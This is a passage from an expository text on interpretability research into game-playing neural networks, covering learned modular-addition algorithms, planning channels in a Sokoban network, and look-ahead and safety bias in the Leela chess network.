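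Even on this small task, many networks learned something other than the Clock or the Pizza. By Zhong and colleagues' test, 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest used straight lines, twisted three-dimensional curves and other arrangements, which the researchers left for later study.

The account of the Pizza also had a gap. Zhong and colleagues had listed the layer's outputs for every possible input and confirmed that the network doubles the angle. They showed how a few absolute values could do this approximately, but found more complicated versions in real networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that listing the outputs treats the layer as a black box, and sets out to explain how its units double the angle together. The paper describes the layer as doing numerical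 integration, which means approximating a continuous total by adding up many separate pieces.

### One procedure or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They compare it with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about working out a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

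A unit in a network could help in the same way if its wave repeated every seven numbers, because it would respond to all numbers that leave a certain remainder when divided by seven. When p is prime, like 59 or 113, no wave divides the numbers this evenly. But each unit still responds strongly to some numbers and weakly or not at all to others, so it narrows down the answer. In the earlier example, frequency 52 could barely distinguish the right answer from one 50 away, but the other four frequencies ruled out the wrong one. McCracken and colleagues call this procedure an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

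Their theory also predicts roughly how many frequencies a network needs. If there are n possible answers and the network uses m random frequencies with equal weight, they prove that the right answer beats every rival by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. For a million possible answers, twelve are enough. McCracken and colleagues trained networks of different kinds with many values of n, and the number of frequencies grew about this slowly. When they replaced the first-layer units with simple waves, the networks' accuracy usually didn't drop.

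The researchers had expected networks to learn the exact theorem whenever n could be factorised. With n = 66, networks did prefer frequencies that divide 66, but many used only one such frequency alongside others that don't, and the units for both kinds behaved alike. So the researchers loosened their hypothesis to cover both kinds. The new version fits more networks, partly because it is less specific about each one.

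Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that run the same search but store the list of places still to visit differently. The shared description can explain why a handful of frequencies is enough, but predicting which sums are most likely to go wrong if the network is damaged requires knowing whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza.

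*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), an earlier attempt at a general account, built on the work of Nanda and colleagues to study whether networks trained on related mathematical tasks, such as combining two reorderings of a list, all find versions of the same solution. According to McCracken and colleagues, later researchers trained networks on reorderings under identical conditions and found that they did not work as the paper claimed. This is a reason for caution, because an explanation can be mathematically elegant and fit many measurements but still be wrong about the steps a network follows.

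A network with a single hidden layer and a fixed code for each number uses every available frequency, about n/2 of them. Adding another layer, or letting training set the code, reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why this happens or how many units each frequency needs.

### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make the level impossible. The standard computer version has four boxes and a ten-by-ten board whose outer squares are all walls.

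In 2019, Guez and colleagues designed the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, for such games. The network is recurrent, so it carries activations over from one move to the next. It has three convolutional layers and runs through them three times before each move, or nine layers of calculation in a row. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids of activations with one number for every square of the board. The layers work mainly through kernels, three-by-three grids of weights shared by all squares.

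Unlike AlphaZero, the DRC has no hand-written search and no built-in program for working out where a push will move a box. In training, the version that researchers have studied most gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 at every step. It trained on 900,000 levels for two billion steps.

The trained network behaves as if it plans. When researchers make it wait six steps before its first move, so that it can keep calculating, its success rate rises from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. But a network with many heuristics might also benefit from more time. Researchers had to look inside the trained network to find out whether it represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one.

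*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) both report evidence of this from probes. For each square, Bush and colleagues used probes to predict whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the player would later push a box off it and which way. The probes predicted both far better from the network's activations at that one square than from the image of the board at the same square.

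When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive calculations, the paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a path that didn't work with a longer one. This looked like bidirectional search, a standard method that works from both ends of a problem at once. They also showed that changing the plan in the activations could change what the player did. By their definition, a system plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

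### Where the network keeps its plan

Those studies showed that the network had a plan, but not how the weights produced it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They looked through all 96 channels and found that they could read many of them without probes. In a channel for pushing boxes right, a strong activation at a square means that a box there will later be pushed right.

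| What the channels hold | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future pushes of boxes | 20 |
| Future steps of the player | 10 |
| Future moves in more than one direction | 29 |
| The next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The first three groups contain 59 channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels. Having several channels for each direction lets the network store plans that overlap. If one box must go right through a square and another must later go down through the same square, a short-term channel can hold the first push while a long-term channel holds the second. Once the first push is over, the second moves into a short-term channel. The short-term channels mostly cover the next ten moves, and the long-term ones mostly cover moves ten to fifty steps ahead.

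To test these labels, the researchers erased what certain channels had stored from earlier moves and let the network recalculate those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing more channels might do more damage regardless of what they contain, so the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the share by 41.3%. The plan is therefore mostly in the path channels, but the others also store something useful, since erasing them still reduced the share of levels solved.

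In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues changed activations to make the player take a different move from the one it was about to make. Editing the channels for box pushes and player steps together worked in 88.1% of cases. Editing only the box channels worked in 86.3%, and editing only the player channels in 53.2%. The researchers explain the lower figure by noting that the player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Editing through probes worked less well, at 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player. They think the probes had also picked up channels that merely happened to vary with the plan.

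### How the plan grows, fails and wins

Because the researchers could read the path channels, they could also read many of the weights between them. When a new level appears, one set of kernels recognises the boxes, the targets and the player, and marks a few likely moves next to them. Other kernels, called plan extension kernels, then extend these moves into longer paths.

Suppose a box has a clear path to a target six squares to its right. The plan needs six pushes to the right, the first from the box's starting square and the last from the square before the target. In a simplified version, the network starts by marking those two squares. A forward kernel copies marks one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies them one square to the left. After two rounds of copying, all six squares are marked and the plan is complete. Other kernels copy marks from one direction's channel to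 another's, which lets a path turn. These kernels are weaker than the ones that extend a path straight ahead, so the plan tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

These kernels encode where a box will be after a push, so they contain some knowledge of the rules. Training also taught the network when to stop extending a path. Walls and targets add negative values to the path channels, which cancel the marks that would otherwise spread into a wall or past a target.

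The negative values also help the network drop bad paths. The extension kernels copy negative values just as they copy positive ones, so a dead end can weaken the path leading to it, square by square. In one level, the plan growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could go straight on or turn. It went straight on, because the kernels that extend a path straight are stronger, then hit a wall, turned and hit another. A negative value formed at the second wall and spread back along the path, and the plan switched to the other branch at the junction. When the researchers forced the value at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall.

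They then tested this on 512 levels, looking for moments when a planned push suddenly lost more than half its strength just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The researchers think the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels also have other uses, such as choosing between plans.

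When two plans would push the same box in different directions, the short-term channels for those directions weaken each other. As an invented example, suppose a push to the right has a strength of 0.6 and a push down has 0.5, and each loses half of the other's strength at every step. After one step their strengths are 0.35 and 0.20, and after two they are 0.25 and 0.025. By the third step the push down is below zero, while the push to the right is still at about 0.24. The network's real calculation has more parts, but a small initial lead can decide the outcome in the same way. In a level with two equally good paths, the network normally kept just one. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels that let the two directions weaken each other, both paths stayed active.

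The weights behind this competition had taken on their final pattern after 19 million steps, less than 1% of training, and afterwards mainly grew stronger. The researchers also examined four networks trained from other seeds, labelling their channels automatically. All four had path channels for the near and the more distant future, and kernels that extended plans in both directions. Most also showed the same clear pattern of competition.

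Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this network is a mesa-optimizer, with a search and an objective of its own. The search has good support, but the objective is harder to identify. The researchers liken the path activations to estimates of how good each push would be, since targets strengthen them and obstacles weaken them. But although training penalised every step, the activations don't measure path length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because completing a shorter plan takes fewer rounds of copying. Whether that amounts to a represented objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

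The account of the network is also partial, as the researchers acknowledge. 21 channels have no label, and the researchers can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. The network sometimes chooses a different plan after a small change that shouldn't matter, such as moving the player by one square. The simple forward or backward pattern appears mainly in averages over the kernels, and many individual kernels don't match it. The researchers studied only this architecture and this game, and they accept that other networks may learn to plan differently.

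### Description, prediction and control

A compact description of the procedure is the hardest to achieve of the senses of understanding set out earlier, and the addition network comes close to having one. It has over 200,000 weights, but a person can state its procedure with one formula, five frequencies and the strength of each. From this description, a programmer could write a program that gives the same answers with similar scores, without copying any weights. For Sokoban, a programmer could write a planner that marks pushes, extends them from both ends and drops the dead ends. It would resemble the network but often play differently, because nobody could specify the order in which the network deals with the boxes.

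Anyone who can add can predict the addition network's answers without understanding the network, because the answers are nearly always correct. A description is more useful if it predicts what happens when something changes. The formula for addition does this, since it shows which frequencies the network needs and which sums a Pizza network will do poorly on if only one circle is left.

The Sokoban researchers similarly predicted that if the network chooses whichever plan is completed first, giving a long path a head start should make the network choose it. They set up a level with one path of 13 moves and another of 7, and placed partial plans for both in the network's activations, each two squares short of completion. The network took the longer path, whose plan arrived with a stronger activation. When they left the longer plan three squares short and the shorter plan two squares short,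 the network took the shorter path. Someone who had only watched the network play would probably have concluded that it prefers short paths, and would have predicted the first case wrongly.

For addition, some researchers have tried to use the procedure to control what training produces. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes changes to the architecture that force the activations into a suitable geometric shape or make the network combine the two numbers without regard to their order. The researchers wanted to make memorising difficult, and they expected the network to go straight to the general solution.

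Taufeeque and colleagues improved a trained Sokoban network that had trouble with boards much larger than those in its training. They found that the activations in its path channels faded as a plan grew, so it couldn't extend a plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. They therefore multiplied by a constant the weights of the kernels that maintain and extend plans. Multiplying all the network's weights didn't work as well. They also had to replace the output layer, which fits only ten-by-ten boards, with a small probe that reads the next move from the activations.

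With this change, a network trained only on ten-by-ten boards solved a forty-by-forty level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.2 solved the level and that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The researchers knew which weights to change and in which direction, but had to find by trial how large the change could be.

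## What chess networks know, and what decides the move

Researchers have largely recovered the procedure that networks use for modular addition, but nobody has done the same for a strong chess network. The most studied Leela Chess Zero network has about 95 million weights, several hundred times as many as the addition network, and there is no formula for good chess to compare it with. Researchers have therefore asked narrower questions: whether a network's activations contain particular information, whether that information affects the choice of move, and whether it determines it.

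A chess network can hold information about a position that doesn't decide its move. In an invented example, a network is choosing between a queen capture and a retreat, and scores the retreat at 0. It gives the capture 3 points for leading to mate and subtracts 4 for exposing the king, for a total of −1, so it retreats. The network uses the information about the mate, since the capture would otherwise score −4, but the exposed king decides the move. The activations also record that the opponent has both bishops, but the weights multiply this by zero, so it has no effect.

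### Human concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. The researchers, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, took many of the concepts from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, which gives separate scores for features such as material, king safety, threats and pawn structure. Each concept is a number that a program can calculate for any position.

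To look for a concept in one layer, the researchers ran positions through the network, saved that layer's activations, and trained a probe to predict the concept's score from them. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. They repeated this for different layers and for copies of the network saved at different points in training, then plotted how well the probes did. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives the example of the bishop pair (having both bishops), which the network represents most clearly very late in training and in its middle to late layers.

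Probes could accurately predict many of the concepts from the trained network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and nothing in its loss rewarded human-like play. McGrath and colleagues also studied the openings AlphaZero played during training and found that its knowledge of openings developed quickly around the time many human concepts became predictable from its activations.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept, partly because the probe may be calculating the concept itself. A material count, for example, adds up a fixed value for each piece. AlphaZero's input already has a separate grid for each type of piece, so a probe could calculate the count directly from the input. A probe on a later layer is informative only if it does better than a probe on the input. King safety is harder to calculate, so an improvement from layer to layer would be better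 evidence that the network is calculating it.

The probe may also have found something that is only correlated with the concept. A player under attack often has fewer pieces near the king, and a probe for king safety could do quite well by counting them. Even if a layer does represent king safety, later layers may not use it. A probe can also fail because it's too simple to read a concept that the network represents in a complicated way, so failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

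Researchers learn more from a probe when the input doesn't contain the information in a convenient form. In 2024, Adam Karvonen studied a language model trained only on the written moves of chess games. The model never received a board, so it had to infer where the pieces were from the moves. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports that Karvonen found that the model represented the board internally and used that representation in its calculations.

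### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probing for human concepts can only find what someone has thought to look for. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts that people didn't already have.

They described a concept by a list of multipliers, one for each activation in a layer, most of them zero. Multiplying each activation by its multiplier and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. They chose the multipliers by comparing lines of play from AlphaZero's search, so that positions along the line AlphaZero preferred had to score higher than positions along worse lines.

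Suppose a layer has four activations and the multipliers are 0, 0.5, 0 and −0.25. A position on the preferred line with activations of 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.3. A position on a worse line with activations of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0. The first and third activations don't affect the score because their multipliers are zero. Keeping most of the multipliers at zero makes the list less likely to fit coincidences in the chosen positions.

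Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's training history to pick complex positions to study. They then filtered the concepts for usefulness, by testing whether another AI agent could learn them, and for novelty, by comparing the main patterns in human games with those in AlphaZero's games.

The concepts had no names, so the researchers made chess puzzles to illustrate each one. Four of the world's top grandmasters first tried some of these puzzles without help. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, including part of its search tree, and all four did better on new puzzles based on the same concepts. With so few players, it's hard to tell how much they learned about the individual concepts and how much they got better at guessing what AlphaZero would play.

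The comparison also suggested why some of AlphaZero's choices look strange to people. AlphaZero is trained to judge positions assuming optimal play, while a human player may prefer a position that is easier to handle. The method searched only for concepts that a weighted sum can express, and it was designed to explain each plan with a single concept, though a plan may well combine several.

The grandmasters' improvement is good evidence that the network contains chess knowledge that people can learn. But we can't infer from it whether the network uses these particular multipliers to choose a move. The researchers selected them because the scores matched AlphaZero's preferences, and a score can match a preference without causing it.

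### Look-ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether Leela's network takes future moves into account when it computes its policy for the current one. The researchers ran the network without its usual search and intervened on it.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares and passes information between squares through attention. Each layer has 24 attention heads. For every pair of squares, a head calculates how much information the first should take from the second, giving 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers per head. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes this kind of design, reports that the design raised Leela's strength by more than 100 Elo points. The design also lets researchers examine what the network stores about a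 particular square.

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black's h-pawn takes the knight, which opens the h-file, and White's rook gives mate on h4 on the third move, counting both players' moves. At the start, h4 is empty and the knight blocks the rook from reaching it. If the network chooses the knight move partly because of what the rook will do later, its activations for h4 should affect the choice.

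Jenner and colleagues tested this on many puzzles, using a method called activation patching:

1. They ran the network on the puzzle and recorded the probability of the correct move.
2. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that made the correct move much less likely. They chose changes that hardly affected a weaker network, to avoid ones that a simple heuristic would respond to. They then ran Leela's network on the changed board and saved its activations.
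3. They ran the network on the original puzzle again, but at one layer they replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed board. The remaining layers then ran normally.
4. They measured how much less likely the correct move had become, and repeated the test for every square and layer.

They measured the effect in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. A fall from 80% to 50% and a fall from 5% to about 1.3% both reduce the log-odds by 1.39, so the measure also works for moves that are already unlikely.

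The squares where future moves would land, which would include h4 in the example, had unusually large effects. This shows that the network uses what it stores on those squares.

In a second test, the researchers looked for attention heads that carry information from the third move's target square to the first move's (here, from h4 to g6). They set only the number for that pair of squares to zero, out of the 4,096 in a head. In head 12 of layer 12, this often made the correct move much less likely.

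They also trained probes to predict the third move. A probe used the square where the first move would land to predict where the third would land, then predicted which square the third move would start from. These probes compare two squares at a time by multiplying their activations, with a trained weight for each product. As a check, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek later repeated the tests on 23,601 puzzles that Leela's network solves, in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026). Their probes predicted the third move with 90% accuracy.

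The three tests are good evidence of look-ahead, if that means using information about future moves. But the network might be recognising a familiar pattern, such as a knight check on g6 followed by a rook on the h-file, rather than playing out the moves one after another. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the exact algorithm. They also tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not say whether the network compares several. Researchers had come much closer to describing a procedure for Sokoban, where they traced how the weights extend a plan and drop it at a dead end.

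Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela's network considers more than one possible sequence of moves. The network could process information about the board up to seven moves ahead, using similar internal mechanisms for nearer and more distant moves. But the results varied a lot with the position, so the network does not always look that far ahead.

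### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles in which a network's look-ahead identifies the winning move but the network doesn't play it.

The researchers used the logit lens, a technique that shows which move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. In Leela's network, each layer adds its results to a running total for every square and then rescales the total. To read a move after layer 8, for example, they set the results of all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling. They then passed the total to the part of the network that produces the policy, a probability for every legal move.

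The layers in between never have to produce a move during normal play, so these readings might have been meaningless. To check them, the researchers made a player out of each layer and held a tournament. The player that used only the prepared input was rated 351. Ratings rose to 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the whole network. Players made from the middle layers were weak, but their choices often made sense to a chess player.

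In one puzzle, the winning line begins with a knight sacrifice on g3. The input alone favoured queen moves, the early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured a queen check, and layer 12 favoured moving the rook to h6, which is the right move once the knight has been taken. The last layers corrected this, and the whole network gave the sacrifice a probability of 87.5%.

In other puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output didn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They searched a database of about 900,000 puzzles for tactical positions that were hard for a weaker network and in which the opponent's reply was fairly predictable. For the forgotten set, they also required Leela's network to assign every later winning move a probability above 50% once it was given the first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved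 ones that met the shared criteria. These figures don't measure how often forgetting occurs in ordinary games, because the researchers selected unusually difficult positions.

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still had the correct move after the attention step of its last layer and lost it only in the final calculation. With so many layers making different guesses, some will be right by luck, but a lucky guess in an early layer is a poor explanation for most of these puzzles.

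Sandmann and colleagues then checked whether look-ahead had failed in the forgotten puzzles. Activation patching gave much the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's target square mattered most in the middle and late layers. Its importance faded after layer 11, as information about the third move passed to the first move's target square. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy. In 61.6% of the puzzles, removing one particular number in head 12 of layer 12 had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 numbers.

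By this test, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles where patching was possible. It's less clear how often the network needed look-ahead to find the solution. Among 2,068 puzzles with look-ahead present and the correct move first after layer 13, removing the single number knocked the move out of first place in 29.9% of cases, while removing all the others did so in only 9.8%. Removing a similar number in a second head as well raised the share to 44.4%. These shares are lower bounds on how often the network needed look-ahead, because information can travel by other routes. But in some puzzles, the earlier layers may have ranked a capture first that happened to be right.

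### A mate that the last layers dropped

In one forgotten puzzle, the player can force mate in two, starting with a queen capture on f1 that gives check. The network retreats the queen to c8 instead, which leaves the player about five pawns behind according to Stockfish. This is how the probabilities of four queen moves changed:

| Queen move | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
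|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes on f1, check | 0.5% | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Takes on h2, check | 0.5% | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| To c8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| To d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The winning move already leads after layer 0, but probably not because the network has calculated the mate. The capture on h2, which also gives check, scores well at that point too, even though it loses badly. The two moves separate clearly only at layer 12, which contains the head that carries information about the third move. The probability of the winning capture rises to 88.3%, while that of the capture on h2 falls to 3.3%.

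Layer 13 and the final layer then reverse the decision, so look-ahead does not decide the move. It still has some effect on the final policy, since removing the single number in head 12 of layer 12 lowers the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, a drop of about 1.8 in log-odds.

At the starting position, the value output gives the player a 1.4% chance of winning and a 96.0% chance of losing. Given the position after the capture on f1, it puts that player's chance of winning at 99.8%. After the retreat to c8, it gives 0.3%. The network can therefore recognise the win one move later, even though neither output shows it at the start.

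This is typical of the forgotten puzzles. In 97.0% of them, the value output gave the player better winning chances after the correct move than after the move the network preferred. But it had to evaluate the positions after both moves. Its average forecast was a 21.6% chance of winning at the puzzle position itself, compared with 75.6% after the correct move. A program that tried each move and compared the values would usually avoid the policy's mistake, and Leela's full search does something similar.

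### Pushing the network away from safe play

The winning line involved giving up material in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the correct first move was a check in 76.9%. The network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3% of them. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers had learned to favour safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

To measure this, they again used scores from Stockfish 8, this time for the moves a layer favoured rather than for what its activations contained. For each legal move, they calculated how much the move would change a score such as king safety. They then averaged the changes, using the layer's policy as weights:

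average change = p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + p₃Δ₃ + …

Here p is the probability of a move and Δ is the change it makes. Suppose three moves change a player's safety by 40, −20 and −60 hundredths of a pawn. The average change is 2 for a layer that gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and −28 for one that gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the second layer favours riskier moves. Across many positions, the early and middle layers of Leela's network favoured aggressive moves, while the later ones gave more weight to the player's own king and the opponent's threats.

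This showed that the shift happens at about the right place, but not that it causes the mistakes. To test that, the researchers changed the network's activations, a technique called steering. They used ordinary positions to find the direction in which small changes to a layer's activations would most increase the final policy's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. Then they pushed the activations the opposite way:

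new activations = old activations − α · s · g.

In this formula, g is the direction, scaled to length 1; s is the average size of the layer's activations; and α sets the strength of the push. The best result came from layer 13 with α = 0.5, a push half the average size of that layer's activations. With this push, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the layer or the strength.

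They had chosen these settings on a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, where steering raised the share the network solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. With steering, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed but failed 129 it had previously solved. Random pushes helped much less.

The experiment supports the explanation that a learned preference for safety overrides the solution. But steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved without it. Those puzzles had no earlier solution to restore, so steering must also help in some other way. Many chess puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks, so a network that takes more risks may do better on them for that reason alone. The researchers acknowledge that puzzles are unusual in this respect. They also don't know how the network's weights produce the preference, and Stockfish's scores may not match what the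 network represents.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela's training uses on each forgotten puzzle, to check whether training had taught the network the wrong answer. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards that move. The positions most likely never came up in training. The network seems to have learned a preference that worked well in its training games and applied it to positions where it fails.

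Removing the last layer would still make Leela much worse, because the whole network's rating was almost 600 points higher than that of the player made from layer 13. With search turned on, Leela solved the forgotten puzzles if it had enough time. It needed more time with the final policy than with the policy from layer 13, but the final layer helped on puzzles that the final policy already solved.

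### Explaining one of Leela's moves

Researchers can now partly explain why Leela's network moved the queen to c8. The network favoured the winning capture up to layer 13, but the last layer ranked two quiet queen moves above it. Look-ahead contributed to the capture's probability, which researchers can show by removing one number and seeing the capture become less likely. Given the general results, a preference for safety is a plausible reason for the change in ranking.

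The researcher can't yet say how the last layer calculated that preference, or why it rated c8 above d7. The researcher also couldn't have predicted the mistake from the attention heads that carry look-ahead, since the same heads also work in puzzles that the network solves. Knowing that a position calls for a sacrifice isn't enough to predict a mistake either. In the general set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones, but there were so many more solved puzzles that the network solved at least three sacrifice puzzles for each one it forgot.

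If Leela uses search, the explanation of its move also has to include the search, which may override a bad first guess from the policy.

Some newer work tries to trace more of the calculation behind a single move. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention and ordinary layers of Leela's network with sparse versions, in which only a few parts are active at a time. The sparse versions capture most of the original calculation and are easier to follow. In a case study, the researchers found paths through the network that corresponded to tactical considerations, which they could test by intervening in the network. They also found that the network processes several considerations in parallel. Their method may allow fuller explanations of particular moves, though parts of the calculation that the sparse versions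 leave out could still matter in a close decision.

Other researchers have studied what individual parts of a network do. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) reports an attention head that suppresses "aimless" knight moves in Maia-3, a chess model with 5 million weights. This can explain why the model avoided a certain knight move, but not why it chose a particular move from the thirty others.

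## Whether a strong strategy can be stated compactly

Researchers can explain parts of a chess network's decision, but nobody has written down the whole procedure of a strong chess or Go network. Researchers may only need more time, or the procedure may be too long for anyone to state, however clearly they can see inside the network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the second explanation could well be true of networks that play Go, and of brains.

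### The argument from compressibility

Their argument has four steps:

1. Understanding a system requires a compact description of it.
2. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at noughts and crosses, but strong play at Go seems to need a very large number.
3. A network that plays Go well reflects the complexity of the game, so it probably has no compact description.
4. The code that trains the network is compact.

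Therefore, at least for now, the training code offers the best understanding of the network that people can have.

Lillicrap and Kording report that people who build networks feel a compact description is necessary, though they don't try to prove this first step. They add that such a description is useful, since someone who understands a few pages of training code can adapt it to other problems. For a trained network, they hold that a good description would let a programmer write a strong Go network without training it, a standard much like the second half of Filan's test.

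Whether a strong strategy can be stated compactly depends on how much the later rules add. Suppose the first rule of a strategy adds 100 points of playing strength and each later rule adds half as much as the one before. Ten rules then give 99.9% of the strength that any number of rules could. If instead the second rule adds 1/2 of 100 points, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4 and so on, ten rules give only 20% of the strength that a million rules would, and a thousand rules give 52%. Lillicrap and Kording did not measure how much each rule adds in Go, but they think the game resembles the second case because nobody has found a compact way to judge a Go position, even after centuries of instructional books.

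They also mention the number of possible games, but this doesn't determine how long a good strategy has to be. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games. For Go, they count only reasonably probable games, with 800 moves and 100 options per move, and get 10¹⁶⁰⁰. A fact that rules out half of these leaves about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷, so it hardly helps. In the counters game, a pile of 1,000 allows more than 10²⁶⁰ games, yet leaving a multiple of four is still perfect play.

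People can also easily misjudge how many rules a game needs. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) gives five rules for the second player in noughts and crosses, in order of priority: win, stop the opponent from winning, take the centre, take a corner, take a side. These rules secure a draw against an opponent who opens in the centre, but they can lose to one who opens in a corner. The second player takes the centre, the opponent takes the corner opposite their first, and the second player, following the rules, takes a third corner. The opponent then blocks the second player's line by taking the last corner, which also threatens to complete two lines at once. Taking a side instead of the third corner would have kept the draw.

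A rule about double threats would fix the list, but it counts as one rule only for a player who can already spot a double threat. The length of a description therefore depends on what its reader can do. For a reader with unlimited time, even perfect Go can be described in one sentence: search every continuation to the end and choose the best. The program would fit on a page, but no computer could finish running it.

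AlphaZero's weights have a short description of a similar kind. Lillicrap and Kording say that most of the information in a trained network comes from a complicated world, by way of the training data. This is true of a network that learns from photographs, but AlphaZero generated its own games, so its weights follow from its code, the rules of chess and some random choices. Nobody could use this description to work out why the network prefers one move to another. If a compact description must be one a person can follow and use, the training code compactly describes how engineers made the network, but not how it plays. The dispute over TD-Gammon shows that people can know every line of the training code and still disagree about why it worked.

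### Perfect play from a table

Chess endgame tables, or tablebases, are an extreme case of a strategy that is fully open to inspection. Programmers have completed them for all of the more than 400 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. To choose a move, a program looks up the position that each legal move leads to and picks one that keeps the win and brings it closer. It plays perfectly, and anyone can check any entry. But the table doesn't contain a plan, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

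A short strategy may still exist for some of these positions. Suppose White has a king and a pawn on a5, Black has only a king, and the white king is too far away to help. The pawn needs three moves to reach a8 and become a queen. Players imagine a square with corners at a5, a8, d8 and d5. If the black king can step into this square, it catches the pawn. Otherwise, the pawn becomes a queen. With the black king on e5, Black draws if it is Black's turn and loses if it is White's. Players knew this rule long before there were tables, and it replaces a great many table entries.

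In the 1990s, the English chess grandmaster John Nunn used computer-generated endgame tables to write books, picking out ideas that a player could remember. Players haven't been able to draw such ideas from other parts of the tables. Some forced wins take more than 500 moves, and even strong players can't say what most of those moves are for. Researchers could likewise find that they can turn some of a network's knowledge into rules but can only list the rest.

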